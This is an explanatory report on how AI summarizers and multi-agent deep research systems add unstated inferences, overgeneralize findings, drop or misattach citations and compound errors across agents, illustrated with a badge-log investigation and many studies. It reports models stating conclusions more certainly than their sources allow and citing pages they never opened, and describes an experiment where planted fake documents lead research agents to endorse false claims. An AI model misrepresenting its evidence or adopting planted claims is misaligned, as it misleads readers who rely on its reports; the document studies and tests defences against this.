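- Two have no citation but continue a cited sentence. The page cited there supports one of them.
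- Two have no source at all.

| What the evaluator counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Statements with their own citation and a page that opens | 5/5 = 100% |
| All statements with their own citation, with the paywalled page as a failure | 5/6 = 83% |
| The above, plus the two that continue a cited sentence | 6/8 = 75% |
| Every statement that needs a citation | 6/10 = 60% |

The last row is citation recall. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* calls it the standard measure and reports that current deep research systems do poorly on it.

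Evaluations differ on these points. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Language models often cite this way, but the rule can also attach a page to a sentence that the citation was not meant to cover. Their judge fails a sentence if the evidence is absent or uncertain. Their relevance check reads only the first 5,000 characters of a page, and a support check with the same limit would miss evidence further down. *CompareDR* has separate verdicts for partial support and insufficient material, and under its instructions a page that failed to load should not be treated as a contradiction.

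*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, uses a model to decide which earlier sentences an uncited sentence depends on, and the uncited sentence inherits their citations. In its example, one sentence cites a source for solar cells that reached 45% efficiency in the laboratory. A later sentence, that the higher efficiency will reduce the land solar farms need, inherits that citation. If the source contains nothing about land, the later sentence counts as unsupported. An evaluator who checked only sentences with their own citations would never test it. The later sentence is also a new inference, because it assumes that the laboratory result will carry over to commercial panels. Reports with more inferences may therefore score worse under this rule, even when their explicit citations are equally good.

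Han and colleagues combine several measures into a score for the integrity of a report's evidence. OpenAI's deep research system scored 6.97 and Google's 5.90, while models without web search scored between 1.07 and 2.33. The score isn't a share of citations, so 6.97 doesn't mean that 70% of citations are correct.

### When a correct citation is enough

Whether the system relied on the cited page may not matter to someone checking one fact. If a trustworthy page states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, an answer that names Berlin is right however the model arrived at it. People also cite sources after the fact. A pharmacist who knows a dose by heart may look up a reference later, and nobody objects if the reference is good.

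Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support an output from training data that influenced it. They recommend supporting sources alone for question answering and fact checking. Detecting bias requires tracing the influential data, and debugging a model or auditing what it has memorized requires both. Their paper concerns training data, but the same reasoning applies to retrieved documents. A reader needs supporting sources to check whether a sentence is true, but has to trace what influenced the system to find out why it wrote that sentence.

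The case for faithfulness is stronger when an overseer has to decide how far to trust a system on new material. A model that answers from memory can score perfectly on citation correctness for well-known facts. If a medical guideline then changes, the model may keep giving the old dose while citing the new page. A correctness check would catch this only if someone reran it after the change. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent that lacks evidence for part of a report fills the gap from memory.

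Memory is less of a concern for "Badge 114 entered at 21:02," because a private door log is unlikely to have been in the training data. If the log has that time, the investigator can accept the statement without knowing more about how the system produced it. But no record states that "Rao took the laptop," so even correct citations don't show why the system reached that conclusion. Suppose the folder also contained an old complaint about Rao, and the report cited only the door log and the inventory. Both citations could be accurate even if the system would not have blamed Rao without the complaint. To find out, the investigator could remove the complaint and run the system again. A model may answer differently each time, so the investigator would need several runs with the complaint and several without it before attributing a difference to the complaint.

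## How inference enters a summary without being announced

A summary can cite the right record for every sentence and still contain a conclusion that no record states. An omitted sentence, a change of tense or a single word such as "after" may add the extra premise behind that conclusion. This happens in at least six common ways, and the badge file can illustrate all of them.

### Leaving out the other badge

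Suppose the door log also had a row for badge 127, which entered the lab at 03:15 and left at 03:22. An AI system summarizes the file as "Rao's badge was in the lab for 38 minutes that evening, and the laptop was missing the next morning." Both halves follow from the records, but omitting badge 127 adds the premise that it doesn't matter. Readers expect a summary to mention anything important, so they will probably conclude that nobody else came in.

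Checking each statement against its source can't catch this, because the problem is a row the summary leaves out. A reviewer has to start from the file and look for omitted rows that would change the reader's conclusion.

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark errors in 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They found that 29.7% of the summaries skipped at least one whole turn, usually from the middle of the conversation. Many of these omissions were presumably harmless, since a summary has to leave something out.

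Selection can also change a summary's tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, give the example of a product review that opens with praise and ends with criticism, which a model might summarize mainly from its opening. They tested four models, most of them small and all now old, on product reviews and news interviews. The summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases, and about 6% of summaries clearly favoured the first third of the text over the middle. For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Another model classified the sentiment, so some of the apparent changes may be its mistakes.

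### Widening a finding

The door log records one visit. "Rao uses the lab in the evenings" turns that visit into a habit, on the assumption that the evening was typical. Summaries of scientific research often generalize findings in a similar way.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three changes:

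- A finding about particular people becomes a generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a quantity such as "most" or "75%."
- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary of the trial's conclusion, Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The original conclusion was limited to 26 weeks and did not mention safety.

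Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. For each model and prompt, the table shows how many more of the 100 summaries contained one. The last prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |
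| GPT-4 Turbo | +30 | +30 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |

The paper's main finding, that the worst three models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from the first three rows. These percentages are increases over the abstracts. With the accuracy prompt, for example, 87 of DeepSeek's summaries generalized, compared with 20 of the original abstracts.

Asking for accuracy seems to have backfired, nearly doubling the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models (odds ratio 1.90). The result only narrowly passed the study's threshold for statistical significance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They also suspect that developers train models on human ratings that reward confident, widely applicable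 answers, but they tested neither explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

Experts had also summarized the 100 full articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Their summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did, and the odds that these AI summaries generalized were 4.85 times the odds for the human ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely," and the paper uses similar wording, but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the human summaries generalized, their odds would be 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives about 3.2, which corresponds to 76% of summaries,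 or less than twice as many.

### How far a summary should go

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether a wider claim is a mistake depends on what the summary is for. Readers often want a summary to explain what a study means as well as what its authors measured, and scientists interpret their own results in their discussion sections. Peters and Chin-Yee counted every claim that was wider than the original text's, without judging whether the evidence warranted it.

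One of their own examples supports this criticism. A study found that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary changed little more than "was" to "is." This counts as an overgeneralization, just as the dulaglutide summary does, but it would mislead few doctors.

Grawitch also objects that abstracts are unusually cautious, which makes any summary look bold by comparison. The evidence for this is weaker. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open-weight OpenAI model to rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of academic articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A summary that goes beyond a medical abstract may therefore exaggerate a text that already overstates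 the finding, although this evidence comes from only one model's ratings.

Readers may not want the wider wording either. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disfavoured them. Peters and Chin-Yee argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get claims of the same scope as the original's. That is a reasonable default, and a user who wants interpretation can ask for it.

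Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, which did not reliably make the same generalizations. This was an informal test on a single article, but it raises the question of whether newer systems still have the problem.

### Research reports that sound too certain

Larger tests suggest that they do, at least in long reports. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems for "smoothing," or drawing a conclusion more decisive than the cited documents support. One model extracts the report's main conclusions. Another searches the cited documents for support, and a "skeptic" searches them for anything that limits or contradicts each conclusion. A judge compares each conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

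On ResearcherBench, the largest of the four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, the paper's threshold for materially misleading, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One report named three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run and concluded that using them together would keep a very large model fast. The documents supported each technique in particular settings, but none had tested the combination.

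The systems often hadn't read the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, and a short extract can easily omit the conditions attached to a finding. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

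| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Asking a model to be careful can work, although the 2025 accuracy prompt might suggest otherwise. These instructions directly addressed the strength of claims, and they worked best when the model had the full evidence.

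The exact rates are uncertain. A person scored a sample of the same conclusions and gave at least 3 to only 62% of those that the judge had scored 3 or higher. Some questions, such as "Which approach is more promising, and why?", also presuppose that one option is better, and the model may drop qualifications to justify its choice.

However, a model given full documents and a strict prompt may still add unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize records of clinical trials at temperature 0. The prompts included the trial results and prohibited adding any other information. An annotator scored 51 outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The lowest average score was 1.55, for unsupported claims, and the next lowest was 2.29. The gap is large, though the evidence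 is limited to 51 outputs scored by one annotator.

### What speakers leave unsaid

Suppose the investigator adds an interview in which a colleague remarks, "Rao was finishing up again." The AI system's account reads, "The colleague saw Rao finishing an experiment." This adds the premises that the colleague was there to see it and that the work was an experiment.

People routinely leave out what their listener already knows. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described this as a norm of conversation: speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Anyone summarizing the conversation from outside has to guess what they left out.

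*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) examines such guesses in early language models. In one dialogue, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4 summarized this as a conflict over "their son Johnny." That is a good guess, but nobody in the dialogue says whose child Johnny is.

Two fact-checkers marked passages that misrepresented the dialogue or had no evidence in it. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such passage. The researchers then sorted the errors and called plausible guesses like the one about Johnny "circumstantial inferences." These made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open-weight model, but only 1% of the errors by BART, an older model trained specifically to summarize. These are shares of errors, so BART's is low partly because it made many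 more logical mistakes, such as using the wrong verb.

Four established automatic detectors had a balanced accuracy of between 40 and 50 on the newer models' summaries, no better than guessing. Two of them compare answers drawn from the summary with answers drawn from the dialogue, and the other two test whether the dialogue entails the summary. "Their son Johnny" is hard to catch because it refers to people in the dialogue and contradicts nothing they say. A detector trained on the looser, everyday test of entailment may also have learned to accept whatever a typical reader would assume.

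Ferracane and colleagues improved on this by giving ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error. They added a second step to judge how well the dialogue supported each suspect passage, so that obvious common-sense inferences need not count as errors. The best version scored 70 on the language models' summaries and 76 on those of older models.

More recent models still detect these problems only moderately well. On Ramnath and colleagues' summaries, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 73 at finding added explanations, such as a claim that someone wanted a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry." At finding changes of meaning, they scored 55 and 52, barely better than guessing. The two studies used different conversations, so the scores don't measure progress since 2024. Ramnath and colleagues also noticed that added explanations and invented remarks mostly come at the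 end of a summary, so a reviewer with little time could look there first.

The summaries also presented speakers' claims as fact in 20.8% of cases, which was the most common specific error Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis found.

Sometimes a user's question assumes that the source contains information it doesn't, and the model supplies that information. *FECT* (2025), a paper on call-centre recordings, describes a model that was asked why a customer had called when the transcript contained only a voicemail. It answered that the call was about "the management system."

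### "After" and "because"

"The laptop went missing after Rao's badge left the lab" adds the premise that the laptop was still there at 21:40, though it seems only to put records in order. The inventory doesn't rule out that the laptop disappeared at 19:00, two hours before the badge entered. "The laptop went missing because Rao stayed late" also needs the premise that the visit led to the loss.

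Putting events in order may encourage a model to see causes. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) found that models relied on the order in which a story mentioned events when deciding which event caused which. A timeline of the badge file places Rao's visit just before the missing laptop, but that sequence does not establish cause.

*FECT* exposes this kind of added premise with a checking prompt that splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was what annoyed the customer. The last claim can be false even if the other three are true. A checker that split sentences containing "after" or "because" in the same way would test the link between the laptop and the badge separately from the two records.

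The purpose of a request also affects how careful models are about causal claims. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, six scenarios about companies adopting AI. Each scenario contained a correlation that could not establish a cause, for example because there was no comparison group. The models warned about this in 92% to 100% of responses when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. Asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the warning in at least 71% of cases for every model.

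The experiment tested advice rather than summaries, and a response without a warning did not necessarily make a causal claim. Still, a manager who asks for a summary "so we can decide what to do" might get fewer warnings than a researcher who asks about the same data. The follow-up question is easy to ask, but it only helps someone who already suspects a problem.

### Calling a visit suspicious

"Rao's badge made a suspicious late visit to the lab" adds a premise about what is normal there. If half the staff work until ten, a visit at 21:02 is unremarkable. The label "suspicious" can still be a rearrangement of the evidence if a written site rule classes any entry after 20:00 without a booking as suspicious, and the file shows that Rao had no booking. The rule then belongs to the agreed background premises *B*. Without such a rule, the AI system has presented a judgement as a description.

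Labels can also shape how readers interpret the news. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example with two summaries of the same BBC article. The human summary reports a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The AI summary describes "a growing scandal" over meat products. It adds the premises that the sales are a scandal and that the scandal is growing, and it does not mention the study.

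Pastorino and Moosavi call this "framing", which covers emphasis and omission as well as loaded words. They had three GPT models vote on whether each of 15,499 one-sentence summaries was framed, and compared a sample of the votes with expert judgements. They estimated that people framed about 31% of their summaries of health and science news and 53% of their summaries of political news. Larger models such as GPT-4 often framed a higher share than people did.

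The adjustment for the voters' mistakes is crude. It counts every summary the voters called framed as 0.778 of a framed summary and every other one as 0.163, so no system can score below 16.3% or above 77.8%. The systems are also old. But the human rates are a reminder that a neutral one-sentence summary is hard for anyone to write, especially about politics.

### From "not found" to "did not happen"

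Without the extra row for badge 127, the door log has no entries after 21:40. An AI system might turn this into "Nobody entered the lab after 21:40." That follows only if the log covers the whole night, the badge reader was working, and nobody used another door or followed a colleague in. The system could instead write "The door log has no entries after 21:40," which doesn't depend on any of these premises.

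Summaries can change research findings in the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee give the example of a trial in which drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 summarized this as suggesting that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense implies that this is true of coffee in general, but the trial could have missed a small effect, or one that occurs only in people unlike its participants.

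There is little direct evidence on how often models make this mistake. Alessa and colleagues had models check news reports about events after the models' training data ended, and they warn that a model may wrongly deny that such an event happened. But the models did badly on older news too. Llama-3-8B correctly judged both a true report and its negated version in 26% of cases for news from before its training data ended and 21% for later news, so missing knowledge of recent events explains only a small part of its errors.

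### When readers want the inference

Readers often prefer a summary that fills in the gaps. Calling Johnny "their son" makes a summary of Greg and Betsy's conversation easier to follow, and does little harm if he turns out to be a nephew. Ferracane and colleagues say that such inferences can be reasonable in casual conversation. Ramnath and colleagues accept that retelling a speaker's claim as fact is fine when the stakes are low, but they give a conversation between a bank's agent and a client as an example of when it becomes a problem.

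Some benchmarks try to allow for welcome additions. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), annotators for the earlier FaithBench dataset labelled an addition "benign" if it was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. *FaithBench* (2024) reports low agreement on which additions deserved the label. A system therefore can't safely assume that its user will welcome a particular inference.

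An unmarked inference is most dangerous when someone will act on it without checking the source. Ferracane and colleagues give the example of a summary that infers diabetes from a discussion of a patient's blood sugar. Other things, including steroid treatment, can also raise blood sugar. If the summary goes into the medical record, the next doctor may read the inference as an established diagnosis and have no reason to question it.

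Even a low error rate can matter. Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries. Only 1.47% contained hallucinations, but 44% of those, or roughly 84 sentences, could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

One response is to prohibit inference in medical summaries. The checking prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026) rejects any statement that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge. This would catch the invented diagnosis, but it would also reject "the patient's blood sugar was high" if the source gave only the number. A busy doctor may need to be told that the number is high.

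Marking an inference is usually better than deleting it. "Possible diabetes, inferred from the blood sugar readings; no diagnosis mentioned" alerts the doctor without inventing a medical history. If allergies never came up in the consultation, "allergies not discussed" prompts the doctor to ask about them, while "no known allergies" could lead the doctor to prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient.

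## How errors build up when AI agents pass evidence along

The agents in a deep research system often work from each other's notes instead of the original pages. If an inference enters the notes unnoticed at one step, the next agent receives it as part of the evidence.

### From page to note to report

In most open-source systems, a searcher retrieves pages and reduces them to extracts or short summaries. A researcher turns these into notes with citations. An orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the final report. Developers compress the material to keep the main agent's input short. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of an agent that reads a customer's full order history and passes on only 50 to 100 tokens. The main agent can't check anything the summary left out.

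Suppose a system like this handled the badge file. The searcher copies the rows for badge 114 from the door log and the staff list. The researcher writes "Rao was in the lab from 21:02 to 21:40" and cites both records. The orchestrator receives only this note, writes "Rao spent 38 minutes in the lab that evening," and keeps the citations. Its sentence only rearranges the note, since all it adds is a subtraction, but it is a new inference from the records, which don't establish that Rao was carrying the badge. The orchestrator is using the note as its source and can't detect from it that this premise is missing.

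### Testing each agent against its own input

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues look for the step where such errors begin. They test each agent only against the material it received and assume that this material is right, so an agent isn't blamed for a mistake it inherited. A model asks up to four questions about each sentence, and the first "no" determines the type of error:

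1. Does the agent's input fully support the sentence? If not, the error is a hallucination.
2. Do the cited parts of the input support it without the uncited parts? If not, the error is "uncited input reliance."
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, it is an "uncited output."
4. Do its citations cover the input it needs? If not, it has "insufficient citations."

Only the first type involves unsupported content. In one case, a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings whatever their price. The orchestrator repeated the point correctly but dropped the citation, which counts as an error.

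Hirsch and colleagues ran three open-source systems on 20 research questions. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question and discarded those that needed no citation. For copied extracts, they tested only whether the original page supported them. The table shows the share of samples with an error.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
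| Summary of one page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of all pages returned for a query | 62.0% | none | none |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Steps that handled one document at a time erred in 0.9% to 14.9% of samples. The step that summarized all the pages returned for a query erred in 62.0% of samples, even though AI-Q's search tool returned only three pages per query. This fits the evidence that models have more trouble combining facts than finding them.

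However, the 62.0% comes from a single component, the answer that a commercial search service called Tavily writes above its results. The study doesn't identify the model behind it. The choice of model matters, since GPT-5 nano wrote MS-Agent's single-page summaries and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, wrote TrajectoryKit's much worse ones. A fairer comparison would have one model summarize the same pages separately and then together.

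### Working back from the final report

Many notes never reach the report, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors backwards from it. They started with each sentence that needed a citation but had no adequate one, and tested the agent that wrote it. If that agent had made no error, they followed the supporting passages to the agent that wrote them and tested it in turn, continuing until they found an error or reached an original page.

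| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

A report can have low citation recall even when most of the statements that fail the check are true. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the internal numbers of its notes, which are useless to a reader and count as missing citations. About 71.5% of its sentences failed. If 11% of those failures were hallucinations, roughly 8% of all its sentences were unsupported by the agent's input, though such sentences may still be true. The same calculation for AI-Q gives 41.3% × 0.31, or about 13%, so MS-Agent may have invented less despite its much lower recall.

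The large share of errors attributed to the orchestrator depends partly on the tracing rule. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the search stops at the orchestrator and attributes the error to it. This may help explain why AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8% of its sampled sentences but accounted for only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports.

Some inherited errors would be very hard for a reader to notice. In one AI-Q run, the search summary included a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages, that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the addresses of real articles, and the orchestrator passed on both. In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling cloud servers, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it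 cited. The orchestrator condensed this into general advice to use "managed capabilities," which sounds more cautious and gives a reader less to check.

The study can't separate the effect of an agent's position in the chain from the effect of its model's strength. AI-Q runs its orchestrator on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B. Hallucinations made up 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes and 79% of the researcher's, but the orchestrator's stronger model could explain the difference. In TrajectoryKit, which uses the same small model throughout, hallucinations made up most of the mistakes at every step.

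The judge is also a model, GPT-5 mini. To validate it, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, with two people per sentence and a third to settle disagreements. The judge's label matched theirs for 76% of the sentences, though with a sample of 50 the true figure could be from about 63% to 86%. It agreed with them on which input sentences supported the statement in 75% of the relevant cases. Tracing an error through several agents requires a judgement like this at every step, so the origins of individual errors are less certain than they appear in the table.

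### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with raw extracts from the pages they cited. The other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
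| Raw extracts | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their sentences, and the ± figures are standard errors. Both changes raised recall by about five points, but these gains are only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Still, both changes require few extra resources, and neither noticeably lowered report quality.

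The instruction seems to have mainly reduced missing citations. Sentences without a citation fell from 48% to 13% of the traced errors, while hallucinations rose from about 30% to 40% of the orchestrator's errors. Since there were fewer errors overall, the number of hallucinations probably changed little. Raw extracts are also easier for a person to check against the original page.

### Multiplying the losses

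A simple calculation shows how small losses could build up. Suppose each step keeps a statement correct with probability *f*, and no later step repairs an error. If the steps are independent, meaning that what happens at one doesn't change the chances at the next, the probability that the statement is still correct after *n* steps is

*F* = *f*<sup>*n*</sup>

With *f* = 0.95, this gives 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 after three steps and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 after ten. If the steps have different probabilities, the result is the product of those probabilities.

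The formula underestimates citation recall for the three systems above. For AI-Q, multiplying the rates for extracts, notes and the orchestrator's text gives 0.962 × 0.292 × 0.691 ≈ 19%, but the measured recall was 58.7%. The formula gives 17% for MS-Agent and 3% for TrajectoryKit, compared with measured recall of 28.5% and 7.1%. Not every error is passed on, because an orchestrator can ignore a bad note, and AI-Q's orchestrator receives raw extracts as well as notes.

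The formula also overstates the damage in Laban and colleagues' editing test. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept losing content as fast as it did in the first two edits, it would have finished at about 72 (100 × 0.968¹⁰). It finished at 80.9, with almost no loss over the last four edits. But a high score early on doesn't guarantee a high final score. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits and finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

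How much errors build up depends on what each agent has to do. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass along a brief containing twelve facts, each seeing only the previous message. After six handoffs, a strong model still had at least 97% of the facts in every message format tested, while a very small model had 61% to 82%. A strong model therefore loses little when it only copies, but researchers and orchestrators also select, combine and interpret evidence.

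Copying a message faithfully also preserves its errors. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chain, the wrong name was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. No model could have corrected it from the message alone, because nothing else in the brief implied the right name.

Errors at different steps are also not independent. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on chains of calculations in which each step used the previous result. In chains of eight steps, Llama 3.1 8B got 54% of steps right when it started each one from a correct history, but 17% when it continued from its own work. Most of this gap came from wrong results carried forward from earlier steps. When the scoring gave credit for continuing correctly from a wrong number,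 an earlier mistake reduced the model's success by only about 15%. The sample was small, and a stronger model in the study made no errors.

Independence also matters for checking. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on one model tend to share blind spots and may accept each other's errors as valid input.

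It is harder to tell how often early errors spoil later work in practice. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined six deep research systems on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. In the Google and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the run. Yet in the five systems whose plans were visible, fewer than 2% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. That figure excludes false claims that entered the report without affecting the plan.

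An error that spreads can become visible far from its origin. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a median of five recorded hops between these two points in 95 failed runs. In 90% of the runs by one system, Magentic-One, the record contained unused evidence that contradicted the error. A reviewer who reads only the last note before the report would often miss the origin of the error and the evidence against it.

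### When the page itself is wrong

Even if every agent passes evidence along faithfully, the final conclusion can be false if one of the source pages is false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generated convincing documents to support it. One set described a new setting in a chemistry program that supposedly made simulations at least 17.3% more accurate. The researchers added such documents to the search results of two open-source systems, each running on three models, and counted a failure only if the final report endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

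No reports were misled without the documents, but a single document misled 54.7% of them on average. Adding more made little difference, with 61.0% misled by three documents and 58.3% by five. The documents' position in the search results also had little effect, but their style mattered. Three documents written like academic papers misled 61.0% of reports, while the same claims in social media posts misled 37.5%.

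Timing had the largest effect. The false conclusion appeared in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived in the first search, and in 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the system wrote its report. This may be because later searches give the system a chance to find better evidence, which it doesn't have when the documents arrive at the end.

These percentages don't estimate how often deep research misleads people in ordinary use, because Zhu and colleagues made the documents relevant and put them where the systems would find them. Many of the false conclusions were also about things that don't exist, so there may have been no page that directly contradicted them. Even so, no check against sources would catch these errors, because a claim such as "The new setting makes simulations at least 17.3% more accurate" can match its cited page exactly and pass the local test at every step.

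Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the systems, where between 60% and 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. Instructing the system to verify important claims before relying on them reduced this to between 37% and 57%. Having another agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences worked best for two of the models, but for the third it was slightly worse than either alone. The checking agent ran on the same model as the system and searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

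## Checking conclusions that no source states

If a false page misleads every agent in a chain, comparing the report with its sources won't reveal the error, so somebody has to test the conclusion itself by redoing the analysis, trying the conclusion on new data, running an experiment, looking for a formal proof or asking experts. Most of these checks take far longer than looking up a fact in a source, such as a row in a door log, and each can fail in its own way.

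### What experts made of 102 statements

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a research question from a scientist. For up to 12 hours it analyses the data, searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and then it writes reports on its findings. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in a report cites either a paper or a notebook, which is a file containing the code and results of one analysis.

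In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy by having experts judge each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers behind the statements.

| Type of statement | What the expert had to do | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Try to reproduce the result with their own code | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Look for support in published research | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
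| Synthesis | Judge whether the statement reasonably follows from the report | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

The paper gives only the percentages and the total. Only the counts in the table produce all three percentages and add up to 102, and they also match the paper's overall figure of 79.4% (81 of 102). With 19 synthesis statements, the true rate for synthesis could be from about 36% to 77%. The gap between synthesis and data analysis is larger than chance would usually explain, but its size is very uncertain, and three reports are a small sample.

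The data-analysis statements are mostly rearrangements, since a correlation follows from a dataset once somebody has specified the calculation. The synthesis statements, which are mostly new inferences, did worst even though their test was the most lenient. The experts had instructions to assume the background they received from the report was correct and to do no analysis of their own. "Supported" therefore means that the inference was reasonable, though it could still be false.

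It can also start from a false finding. If each synthesis statement depended on one data analysis, and errors in the two were independent, about half of the statements would be reasonable inferences from a correct finding (47/55 × 11/19 ≈ 0.49). Some depend on several findings, which would lower the figure.

### Why citing everything didn't close the gap

One of the reports was about mice whose brains were protected from injury while their bodies were cold. Kosmos measured the share of certain membrane fats that contained polyunsaturated fatty acids, which help keep membranes fluid. The share was 0.3100 in the cold mice, 0.2999 in mice kept warm and 0.3063 in the control group. Kosmos concluded that the change in fats was an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes.

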